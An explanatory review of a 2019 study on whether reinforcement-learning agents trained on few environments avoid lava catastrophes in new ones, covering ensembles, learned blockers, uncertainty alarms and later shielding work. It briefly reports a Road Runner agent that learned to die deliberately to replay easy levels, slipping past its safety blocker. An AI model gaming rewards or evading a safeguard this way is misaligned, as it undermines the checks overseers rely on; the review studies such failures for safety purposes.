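# Kenton, Filos, Evans and Gal on avoiding catastrophes after training in a few environments

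## What did the study ask, and how was the test set up?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Such agents have learned to play video games and control robot hands, but they can fail badly in situations only slightly different from the ones they trained on. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent that masters a limited number of training environments, each containing some danger, will avoid the same danger in environments it has never encountered.

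Standard agents that performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training environments usually avoided danger in new ones, but not always. Averaging the outputs of several networks and vetoing actions that looked dangerous made accidents rarer in small grid-based games but did not eliminate them. In CoinRun, a more demanding video game, averaging brought no significant improvement, though disagreement among the networks helped to predict an accident shortly before it happened.

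### A five-by-five board with one lava cell

The basic experiment takes place in a gridworld, a five-by-five board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The board also contains one goal cell, one lava cell and some walls. The game ends when the agent reaches the goal, for a reward of +1, or steps on the lava, for a reward of −1. If it has done neither after fifty steps, the game ends with a reward of 0. One run of the game is called an episode, and the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy.

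To choose well, the agent needs some idea of what an action will lead to. A value estimate, or Q-value, is its prediction of the total reward that will follow if it takes a certain action in a certain state. The correct values under the best possible policy satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the state that follows. In words: an action is worth what it earns at once plus the value of the best action available afterwards. On the lava board the solution is very simple. Steps cost nothing and a late reward counts as much as an early one, so every move that leaves the goal within reach is worth +1, and a move onto the lava is worth −1. An agent with correct values could stand next to the lava all day and never touch it.

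Real agents only approximate these values. The baseline in the study was a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes the pixels of the board as input and outputs one estimate per action. Training moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation above, using the network's own estimates in place of the unknown true values. During training, the agent sometimes moves at random to discover what the cells do. At test time it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so overestimating the value of stepping left in an unfamiliar layout can lead it into lava on that side.

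Kenton and colleagues ran the game in two settings. In the Full setting, the agent receives an image of the whole board. In the Reveal setting, part of the board starts out masked, and the agent uncovers it through a three-by-three-cell window as it moves, so it may have to search for the goal.

### One game, many starting positions

In this study, an "environment" is a layout of the board, and every layout has the same rules. Kenton and colleagues took their formal setup from *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018). It consists of a single Markov decision process and a probability distribution $P_0$ over initial states. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. A state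 records the whole board, including the positions of the goal and lava, so two layouts are two starting positions of the same game.

The experimenters draw starting positions independently from $P_0$ and divide them into a training set and a test set that share no layouts. The agent learns only on the training set, then gets a single episode in each test layout without further learning. Researchers call this zero-shot generalization.

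Agents need to be tested on new layouts, because an agent that has memorized its training layouts may still cope with small disturbances in them. Zhang and colleagues had tested this in mazes by making the game repeat the agent's previous move a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Agents that had memorized ten mazes kept their high scores under this disturbance but did badly in new mazes.

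The setup makes two assumptions that limit what the experiment can test. The first is that touching lava during training does no harm outside the game. Kenton and colleagues assume a simulator that reproduces the goals, dangers and dynamics of the world in which the agent will later act, and the agent can touch lava there as often as it needs to. Research on safe exploration, by contrast, requires the agent to avoid danger while it is still learning. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a separate test for that problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an island on which a robot must reach a goal without ever entering the water. Both agents they trained learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times before learning to avoid it. In the lava experiment, such mistakes during training would not count against an agent. The assumption is generous, and Kenton and colleagues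 themselves point out that simulations may miss some situations and differ subtly from reality.

The second assumption is that test layouts come from the same distribution as training layouts. Lava looks the same in both, the boards are the same size, and the penalty for touching lava is the same. An agent that walks into lava at test time has therefore failed to generalise from its training layouts to others of the same kind. The mistake can't be due to a changed environment, or to a wrong reward, since the reward used in training penalises lava. Real-world deployment would require broader generalisation, so a failure on the lava board is more informative than a success.

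### Why count catastrophes separately

An agent can fail either by touching the lava, which the study counts as a catastrophe, or by running out of steps, which is a timeout. Kenton and colleagues treat a timeout as an acceptable failure and a catastrophe as unacceptable, and they separately report the percentage of test layouts solved and the percentage ending in catastrophe.

The average reward would blur the difference between dying and timing out. In an invented example, one agent solves 95 layouts in 100 and dies in the other five, for an average of 0.90. Another solves 88, times out in twelve and never touches lava, for an average of 0.88. The first agent has the higher average, but somebody who wanted a delivery robot would probably choose the second.

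The same arithmetic applies to the reward on which the agents train. Waiting out the clock earns 0, so a move that leads either to the goal or to the lava is better on average than waiting if the goal is even slightly more likely. This doesn't affect an agent with perfect knowledge, which never has to gamble. But an agent in an unfamiliar layout may have to, and a reward of −1 for lava calls for much less caution than the word "unacceptable" suggests.

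### How little a few layouts cover

Even a board this small has 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 possible layouts if we ignore the walls, because the agent can start on any of 25 cells, the goal can take any of the remaining 24, and the lava any of the remaining 23. Ten training layouts are less than 0.1% of the total, and 1,000 are about 7%.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the boards in the study have walls and Kenton and colleagues do not describe how they placed them. Walls leave fewer cells for the other objects, but each arrangement of walls allows a different set of layouts, so the true total could be well above or below 13,800.

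Longer training does not make up for the missing layouts. Each DQN trained for a million episodes, so with ten layouts it would have replayed each one about 100,000 times. A computer could generate every layout of such a small board, but the number is deliberately limited to represent cases such as driving, where nobody can list every situation in advance.

### What earlier work had left open

By early 2019, several groups had shown that reinforcement learning agents overfit, doing well in the environments they trained in and poorly in others. These groups had concentrated on training in either one environment or very many, and had paid little attention to what kind of failure occurred.

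Leike and colleagues trained their agents on a single layout of a lava world, in which the agent crosses a lava lake by a bridge. They then tested the agents on a layout with the bridge moved up or down by one cell. With +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, their two agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the new layout. Some ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that spends a hundred steps against a wall scores −100 without coming to harm, so the averages are a poor measure of how often the agents entered the lava. Leike and colleagues also remarked that training on many variants of the lava world would remove most of the test's difficulty, since the new layout would then belong to a familiar family. The 2019 study in effect tested that remark, and familiarity with the family helped less than one might have hoped. The gridworld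 suite is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents its boards to language models as text, without describing the goals, rewards or dangers.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10 to 10,000 mazes, and Kenton and colleagues cite them for the finding that perfect generalization is possible with 10,000. That finding holds for the simplest mazes, which were empty nine-by-nine rooms, and for one type of network. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, averaged −0.1 on new mazes after training on ten, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1, the highest possible score, after 10,000. Fully connected networks, which have no such built-in reason to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, reached 1.6 after 1,000 mazes and 1.9 after 10,000. The DQNs on the lava board were also fully connected.

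Those scores do not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. An agent in the maze earned 1 point for each of two diamonds and 0.1 for the key that ended the game, and lost 1 for hitting a bomb. A run that reached the key would score 1.1 whether it skipped one diamond or took both and hit a bomb.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) also used large numbers of levels. It introduced CoinRun, a game designed for this purpose that Kenton and colleagues later adopted. A character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. After training on 100 levels, agents with a standard convolutional network solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, they solved 89% and 88%, and agents with a larger network solved 98% of both. So CoinRun agents can learn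 to generalize, given enough levels. But the coin is the only source of reward, so a character that dies earns zero, just like one that hasn't reached the coin when the 1,000 steps run out. The success rates therefore don't show whether the agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels mostly by dying or mostly by running out of time.

Training on a few hundred levels soon became a common way to test generalization. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, published in December 2019, recommends training on 500 levels per game and reports a large gap between training and test scores in most of its games with that many levels.

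### The two versions of the paper

Kenton and colleagues first presented their work at SafeML, a workshop on safe machine learning at the ICLR conference in New Orleans, on 6 May 2019. The workshop version contains only the gridworlds. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted it among the five of 35 accepted papers that dealt with long-term safety and value alignment. She reported that averaging networks and blocking dangerous actions both helped, but reduced performance by different amounts.

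On 2 July 2019 the four researchers posted a longer version on the preprint server arXiv under the same title, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019). On the same day OATML (2019), the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, explained it in plain language on its blog. The longer version adds tests on CoinRun, which produced the negative result on averaging. Readers who know the study only from the workshop paper or Krakovna's June summary have therefore seen only the more encouraging results.

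## Do ensembles and a blocker prevent catastrophes in new environments?

On the lava board, Kenton and colleagues tried a plain DQN and five variants of it with simple additions. They trained all six agents on sets of 1 to 1,000 layouts, in both the Full and the Reveal settings.

### Where a single network goes wrong

A DQN's training minimizes the squared gap between its estimates and their targets $y_i$. At iteration $i$ this quantity, called the loss, is

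$$L_i(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,r,s'}\left[\left(y_i-Q(s,a;\theta_i)\right)^2\right],\qquad y_i=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the network's current weights and $\theta^-$ are an older copy, which stays frozen for 1,000 episodes at a time so that the target does not shift with every update. The average is over past moves drawn at random from a memory that holds 10,000. When a move ends the game, the target is just the reward, which is −1 for lava.

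The loss covers only moves that the agent has made on its training layouts. The agent's estimates for a new layout depend on how the network generalizes, and some will be too high and others too low. If the agent underestimates the value of moving into lava, it avoids the lava, so only overestimates do harm. The agent tends to choose overestimated moves because it always takes the move with the highest estimate.

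### Nine networks instead of one

One of the five variants used dropout, a common guard against overfitting that switches off units of the network at random during training, here with probability 0.2. Two others used an ensemble of nine DQNs, trained independently from different random starting weights. The first of these took the mean of the nine estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest mean. The second let each network pick its own favourite and took the most common pick, a rule that *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) treats as an election with the networks as voters. In symbols,

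$$\pi_{\text{mean}}(s)=\arg\max_a \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}Q_i(s,a),\qquad \pi_{\text{vote}}(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{9}\mathbb{1}\{a=\arg\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\}.$$

Averaging works to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each network's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean then has variance

$$\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{9}.$$

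Averaging the nine DQNs cuts the variance to a ninth if their errors are unrelated ($\rho=0$) and does not reduce it at all if their errors are identical ($\rho=1$). The DQNs start from different weights and try different moves, but they train on the same layouts. Averaging can therefore reduce errors caused by their starting weights, but none of the nine has encountered a danger that was absent from those layouts.

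Averaging the networks' scores can lead to a different action than taking a majority vote. In an invented example, the agent stands with lava on its left. Four of the nine networks score "left" at −0.8 and "right" at 0.5. The other five wrongly score them at 0.6 and 0.2. A majority vote sends the agent left into the lava, by five to four. The mean scores are −0.02 for left and 0.33 for right, so an agent that uses the average goes right. The average favors right because the four correct networks predict a large loss from going left, while the other five predict only a modest gain.

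This sensitivity to size can also work the other way, so neither rule is safer in general. If six networks score left at 0.1 and right at 0.3, while three score left at 1.0 and right at 0.2, right wins the vote six to three, but left has the higher mean, 0.40 to 0.27. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) recommends voting because it keeps ensemble members with large values from dominating.

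The published example does not show whether it is better to average the networks' estimates or take a vote. It shows an agent in the Full setting with lava to its left, along with the nine sets of estimates. The mean avoids the lava, and a vote would have too, because only one network would have gone left on its own.

Both rules also discard information about how much the networks disagree. Suppose all nine score one move at 0.30, while seven score another at 0.70 and two score it at −1. The second move has the higher mean, 0.32, so the averaging agent takes it even though two of the nine networks predict lava. Subtracting just half a standard deviation from each mean would reverse the choice, because the second move's score would drop to about −0.03. Kenton and colleagues used disagreement later, as a warning signal in CoinRun, but did not use it to choose actions in this way.

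### A second network with a veto

The fourth variant left the DQN alone and added a blocker, a separate classifier that predicts whether a move will end in lava. While the DQN trains, the program stores every pair of state and action with a label $y$, which is 1 if a catastrophe occurred and 0 otherwise. After the DQN has finished training, the classifier trains on these records by minimizing the cross-entropy,

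$$-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $p$ is its predicted probability of a catastrophe. Confident wrong predictions cost the most.

At test time, the DQN selects its highest-valued move. If $p$ for that move exceeds a threshold (0.5 in the published example), the blocker rejects it and checks the DQN's next-best move, continuing until a move passes. If none passes, the episode ends and counts as neither a solved layout nor a catastrophe. The fifth variant combined the blocker with the mean of nine networks.

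A threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to a needless veto and a fall into lava. If falling into lava is $k$ times worse and the probabilities are accurate, the blocker should veto an action whenever $p$ exceeds $1/(1+k)$. When $k$ is 99, the threshold is 1%. A blocker with that threshold would be far more cautious than the one in the study and would presumably leave more layouts unsolved.

A blocker that rejects every action in a gridworld can end the episode as a last resort, but a moving car has no equivalent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) instead presents a tool for lava gridworlds and similar tasks that chooses the least unsafe action when every action exceeds the permitted risk.

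The idea of a learned blocker came from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), which Owain Evans, one of the four researchers behind the lava experiment, wrote with other colleagues. They wanted agents to learn Atari games without a single catastrophe, even during training. A person watched a new agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier trained to imitate those decisions then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. It prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden outcomes were simple. In Road Runner, where a bird has to stay away from a coyote and can die in many ways, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

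An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker had failed more badly. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy level and score more points. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could do this by waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, and the blocker did not stop it. Saunders and colleagues spent twenty minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

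The blocker on the lava board was added after the agent had stopped learning, which made its task easier because the agent could not search for the blocker's blind spots. It also needed no human labels, because the simulator records when the agent touches lava. Human labelling takes much longer once catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a Pong agent already trained to avoid the forbidden zone would have needed 110 days of human labelling instead of about four hours. The lava-board blocker's task was harder in another way, because it had to judge unfamiliar layouts after learning from the same limited set as the agent it was meant to correct.

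### Fewer deaths on the lava board, but not none

Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN, even with very few training layouts. No agent solved every new layout, though, and when agents failed, they often died instead of timing out. The plain DQN still walked into lava in some new layouts after training on 1,000. The workshop abstract describes catastrophes as "significantly reduced (but not eliminated)", and the abstract of the longer version omits "but not eliminated".

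The failures after 1,000 layouts are more surprising. Without walls, an agent on a five-by-five board can stand directly beside the lava in 80 ways. Each lava cell has at most four neighbours, so ten layouts contain at most 40 of these, and an agent trained on ten will meet some it has never tried. But a thousand random layouts put the lava on each cell about 40 times. Agents trained on that many had almost certainly encountered lava in every position, so the remaining deaths probably came from unfamiliar combinations of lava, goal and walls. A fully connected network has to learn from examples that the goal's position doesn't affect whether stepping into the next cell is fatal.

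With more than 100 training layouts, the DQN with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN but also solved fewer layouts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker may have been over-cautious and vetoed safe moves, but they also argue that in the real world avoiding catastrophes would matter much more than solving most layouts. The paper's more specific account is a better guide than the summary on the OATML blog, according to which the modifications do not harm the share of layouts solved.

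Agents that saw the whole board (the Full setting) solved more new layouts than agents in the Reveal setting, where a mask hides part of it, but the catastrophe rates were similar. This makes sense if the three-by-three window is centred on the agent, because the mask can then hide a distant goal but never lava in a neighbouring cell. The similar rates also suggest that the deaths had little to do with missing information.

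It is harder to tell how much the modifications helped than whether they helped at all. Kenton and colleagues present the results as curves without a table of percentages, and the gridworld curves are means over nine random seeds without error bars. They also do not say whether they trained several nine-network ensembles or combined the nine seeds into one. If there was only one ensemble for each training set, its curve is not an average, and part of its advantage could be luck. The main evidence for a real effect is that most modifications beat the baseline in both settings and over a range of training sets.

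### The same remedy in CoinRun

For the second experiment, Kenton and colleagues simplified CoinRun. They removed the crates and every obstacle except lava, and left the agent six actions: do nothing, move left, move right, jump straight up, jump left and jump right. The simpler game let them train each agent in 10 million steps instead of 256 million. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image.

Kenton and colleagues also changed the learning method to proximal policy optimization (PPO). A PPO agent directly learns a probability for each action and raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. It also learns a value estimate, which it uses to guide training but not to choose actions. They trained five PPO agents independently on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels.

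Kenton and colleagues combined the five agents in two ways. In the voting version, each agent draws an action at random from its own probabilities, and the program chooses the most common one. In the averaging version, the program takes the mean of the agents' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and draws one action from the result. This amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, so one agent that gives an action a very low probability can greatly reduce its combined probability. If four agents in a choice between two actions give "jump" a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.001, the combined probability is about 0.26, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary average.

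Neither version did significantly better than a single agent, in catastrophes or in levels solved. Both improved slightly when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. Two other attempts used dropout. One used it to reduce overfitting, and the other left it on at test time as a less compute-intensive substitute for an ensemble. Both did worse than the ordinary PPO agent.

The plots show the spread of the five individual agents, but each ensemble combined all five, so there was only one ensemble per training set and no interval for its results. Chance alone can hide or create a small difference. For example, an agent with a true catastrophe rate of 10% would typically have catastrophes on 8% to 12% of 1,000 test levels, and retraining it would add more variation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that there was no dramatic improvement, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

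### Is the delay to blame?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that averaging failed in CoinRun because the agent has to avoid danger several steps ahead. When it jumps, it lands in the lava about five steps later and can't change course in mid-air. Catastrophes on the lava board are local, meaning that they happen exactly one step after the dangerous move, and the agent can still turn away until that step. Saunders and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction between "locally avoidable" and "non-local" catastrophes, and had tested their blocker only on the first kind.

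The OATML blog also suggests a more specific problem with crossing a pit, which takes coordinated actions such as a run-up and a jump at the edge. Each of the five agents may have a workable plan, but the ensemble chooses each action separately, so it can combine one agent's run-up with another's jump. This switching is harmless in a gridworld because the agent has no momentum.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm either, because too much else changed between the two games. The ensemble shrank from nine networks to five, the largest training set shrank from 1,000 environments to 200, and the images became far more complex. The algorithm also changed, and so did what the ensemble combined. On the lava board the program averaged predictions of reward, so a network that predicted −1 could lower the mean. In CoinRun it combined preferences among actions, and the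 agents' predictions of what would happen next did not directly affect the choice.

The reward also changed. On the lava board, a timeout scored better than touching lava, but in the modified CoinRun the agent lost 5 points for either. Apart from any discount on later rewards, a CoinRun agent therefore had no reason to prefer a harmless timeout to a fall into lava, and any jump with some chance of success was better than standing still. If all five agents learned to take risky jumps because the reward favoured them, averaging the agents would not have made them more careful.

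### Blockers that look further ahead

Kenton and colleagues report no results for a blocker in CoinRun. The blocker they used on the lava boards would have been little use there, as they acknowledge, because it detects danger only just before a catastrophe. To prevent one in CoinRun, it would have had to block the jump at take-off.

Later blockers, often called shields, attempt this by looking several steps ahead. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, even if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on:

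$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\cdot\,p_{\min}(s').$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of disaster from that state. A jump certain to end in lava has a risk of 1 at take-off. In their sample code, the shield looks 15 steps ahead and blocks actions with a risk above 5%. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) likewise intervenes in gridworlds when the agent's plan proves unsafe within a set number of steps. Both methods need a model of how the environment behaves, and their guarantees hold only if the model represents the dangers correctly.

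Where no such model exists, the shield has to learn one, and that model must also generalize to new environments. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) extends the blocker of Saunders and colleagues by running the agent's policy forward in a learned model and checking the predicted steps with an ensemble of blockers. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a forecasting shield on simulated diabetes patients who were not used in training. Agents that had kept blood glucose within safe limits for the training patients often failed to do so for new ones. The shield predicts how glucose will respond to each candidate treatment and steers the agent away from those it predicts to be dangerous. It increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14% for agents trained with the stronger methods. Results for robots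 are more mixed. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned filter generalized only partly to unfamiliar objects, colours and shapes, and its performance dropped most in a grasping task.

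## Can an agent's uncertainty tell it when to ask for help?

After averaging five networks failed to make the CoinRun agents safer, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the same networks' value estimates could predict a fall into lava. The agents would act as before, but could hand control to a person when a fall seemed likely. Disagreement among the estimates improved the prediction, but mostly just one step before the fall, and mostly for agents trained on very few levels.

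### Turning five value estimates into an alarm

In the modified CoinRun the coin is worth 5 points and lava costs 5, so a value estimate near 5 predicts success and one near −5 predicts failure. At each step the program takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five estimates, combines them into a single signal,

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma,$$

and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to call for help. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the mean and the disagreement count. If $\alpha$ is negative and $\beta$ positive, $U$ rises when the networks predict a poor outcome and when their predictions diverge. The formula resembles the upper confidence bounds that some learning methods use for exploration. There, a large $\sigma$ is a reason to try an option because little is known about it. Here it is a reason to call somebody.

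In an invented example, the five networks' estimates are 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8 in one state and 5, 5, 4, 3 and −2 in another. Both sets average 3.0, so an alarm based on the mean alone cannot distinguish the two states. Their standard deviations are 0.14 and 2.6. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=1$, $U$ is about −2.9 in the first state and −0.4 in the second, so with a threshold of −1 the agent calls for help only in the second state, where the networks disagree.

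The standard deviation $\sigma$ serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data. Like averaging, it fails when the networks share an error. If all five overestimate a state's value by the same amount, $\sigma$ stays small and doesn't trigger the alarm.

To measure how well the alarm works, Kenton and colleagues treated it as a classifier. A step is positive if a catastrophe follows within $dt$ steps and negative otherwise. Making the alarm more sensitive catches more positive steps but also sets off more false alarms. A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of positive steps caught against the share of negative steps that trigger a false alarm. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive step has a higher $U$ than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect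 alarm gives 1. Doubling both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, leaves the curve unchanged because the threshold can double too, so apart from the weights' signs, only their ratio matters.

Kenton and colleagues collected the data by running the agent that averages the five networks' action scores once through each of 1,000 test levels. They drew curves for windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps and for networks trained on 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels.

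With ten training levels and a one-step window, an alarm that included $\sigma$ predicted catastrophes better than one based on the mean alone, and better than chance. This advantage shrank with a longer window or more training levels. Catastrophes were also much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

A likely reason the number of training levels matters is that networks trained on only ten levels have to extrapolate a long way, and each does so differently. Networks trained on more levels have more training in common, so their predictions should differ less. If this is right, disagreement improves the alarm most for the agents that are least fit to deploy.

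The uncertainty bands around the curves come from ten bootstrap samples, which are random redraws from the data of that one run. They indicate how much the result depends on the test data collected, but not how much it would change if five new networks were trained. Anyone using the alarm would also have to choose a threshold in advance, and an agent that has mastered its training levels has few accidents there to base that choice on.

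### A warning in mid-air

The uncertainty alarm works best one step before a CoinRun agent falls into lava. By then the agent is usually in the air and cannot change course, so a human who took over could not prevent the fall.

The design partly explains this. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent that calls for help when it judges that it *has taken* a dangerous action. This suits a car that can still brake. Yarin Gal, one of the four researchers, had studied a similar arrangement for self-driving cars with other colleagues. The design would also suit the lava board, where the agent can turn away until the last step, but the researchers report no test of the call for help there.

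A ten-step window may include steps before take-off, when the jump can still be prevented, but its results are hard to interpret. The label covers all ten steps before the fall, including those when the agent is already in the air. An alarm could score well above chance by detecting jumps that can no longer be saved, and still miss the moments when help would matter. A more useful test would count as positive only the steps from which a competent player could still avoid the lava.

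Kenton and colleagues take the weaker long-range predictions as support for their view that CoinRun is hard because its dangers unfold over time. The results fit that view, but they also mean that the ensemble's uncertainty helps least with those dangers, which were supposed to be the reason the agent needed help.

### Forty true alarms and 995 false ones

A second difficulty is that catastrophes are rare, which a ROC curve doesn't reflect. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 50 shortly precede a catastrophe. An alarm that catches 80% of the dangerous steps and goes off on 10% of the others looks good on the curve, but it produces 40 true alarms and 995 false ones, so only about one call for help in 26 is justified. For half the calls to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

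Whether 26 calls per real danger are too many depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with a call. If every true alarm let the human prevent a separate catastrophe, the calls would be worthwhile whenever a catastrophe was more than 26 times as bad as a call. If only a quarter of the true alarms came in time, it would have to be about 104 times as bad. Alarms on neighbouring steps may also belong to the same incident, so the human might face fewer interruptions, but also prevent fewer catastrophes, than the count of steps suggests.

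Kenton and colleagues recognized that false alarms could waste a human's time, but no person or program took over from the agent in their experiment. They measured how well the agent's uncertainty predicted catastrophes and didn't test whether asking for help would have prevented them.

### Asking at random

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave an agent the helper that had been missing. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. Agents trained this way tend to run to the right-hand wall and ignore the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralization. A second PPO agent, trained on the levels with moved coins, served as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the first agent's next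 action.

The agent asked for help when its action probabilities indicated doubt, for instance when its most probable action had an unusually low probability or the probabilities were spread widely. Trinh and colleagues tried five such measures and set the thresholds using the training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its confidence was lower than it had been on 80% of training steps. With each measure, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure was significantly better than the others.

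However, the agent asked for help at the wrong times. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unexpected place. With the threshold set at the 20th percentile of its confidence in training, the agent asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels, much as it would have in training. Other thresholds gave similar results. Overall, the agent seems to have been about as confident with the coin moved as it had been in training.

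Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual observations, did somewhat better than the confidence measures. It learns to enclose the training observations in the smallest possible sphere and treats anything far from the centre as unfamiliar. It worked best on the agent's internal representation of the image and barely beat the confidence measures when it used the raw image, in which the coin takes up few pixels.

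Trinh and colleagues then let the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. For the same number of requests, asking at random significantly outperformed all five confidence measures and roughly matched the detector. They suspect that random requests did well because many came early in the level, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training a separate program on the test levels to decide who should act. Its results exceeded even those of the expert playing alone. A version that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. A version that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent had not learned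 to represent the coin at all, since running right had always been enough to reach it. If so, no measure of doubt computed from that representation could have reacted to the coin's new position.

This finding is not direct evidence against the alarm built from five value estimates. Trinh and colleagues examined a single agent's uncertainty rather than disagreement within an ensemble. Their agent also failed by missing a coin that had moved, whereas Kenton and colleagues kept the game's rules and dangers unchanged. But five networks trained on the same levels could easily all learn to ignore the same thing.

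### Nineteen environments and no winner

A larger comparison suggests that the problem is not limited to one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a set of tests in which a "novice" agent decides at every step whether to act or let an expert act. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes. At the highest penalty, an agent that always lets the expert act scores roughly zero.

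The most successful method came first in only three of the 19 environments. In several, asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods. Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun experiment.

Danesh and colleagues also found a way to choose a threshold without access to the expert or the test environments. They trained a deliberately weaker copy of the novice and had the ordinary novice act as its expert on familiar tasks. They then used the threshold that worked best for this pair in the real test. The method needs a rough idea of how far the novice's performance will drop in the new environments, but methods that used it performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. Replacing this procedure with a perfect forecast of test performance improved results only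 slightly in most environments, although CoinRun was an exception.

The practical methods therefore lacked something more important than better thresholds. Danesh and colleagues compared them with policies trained directly on the test environments with the expert present. Asking rules learned this way did substantially better in ten of the 19 environments. Policies given the raw observations beat those limited to the novice's internal signals in 15. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to do a task alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract and use.

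The comparison is limited as evidence here because none of the 23 methods measured disagreement within an ensemble, the experts were programs with a fixed penalty for each step of help, and the score did not distinguish catastrophes from harmless failures.

### Warnings from a vision-language model

If an agent's network has never learned to represent a danger, a model trained on other data might still recognize it. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. While an agent learned to drive in a simulator, CLIP compared the view with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Tetteh and Fleming used the scores during training, partly as a bonus for safe-looking scenes and partly to raise the penalty for collisions, but not to trigger requests for help.

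Their paper presents the danger score as an early warning and illustrates this with a single drive in which the score rises several steps before a collision. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the share of catastrophic episodes on the medium setting fell from 41% to 26%. An episode counts as catastrophic if its collision cost exceeds four times the permitted budget, so these rates are not comparable with deaths in CoinRun.

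In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported a larger set of tests with a different pattern. The table compares catastrophe rates for agents trained with and without CLIP.

| MetaDrive setting | June, without CLIP | June, with CLIP | September, without CLIP | September, with CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
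| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

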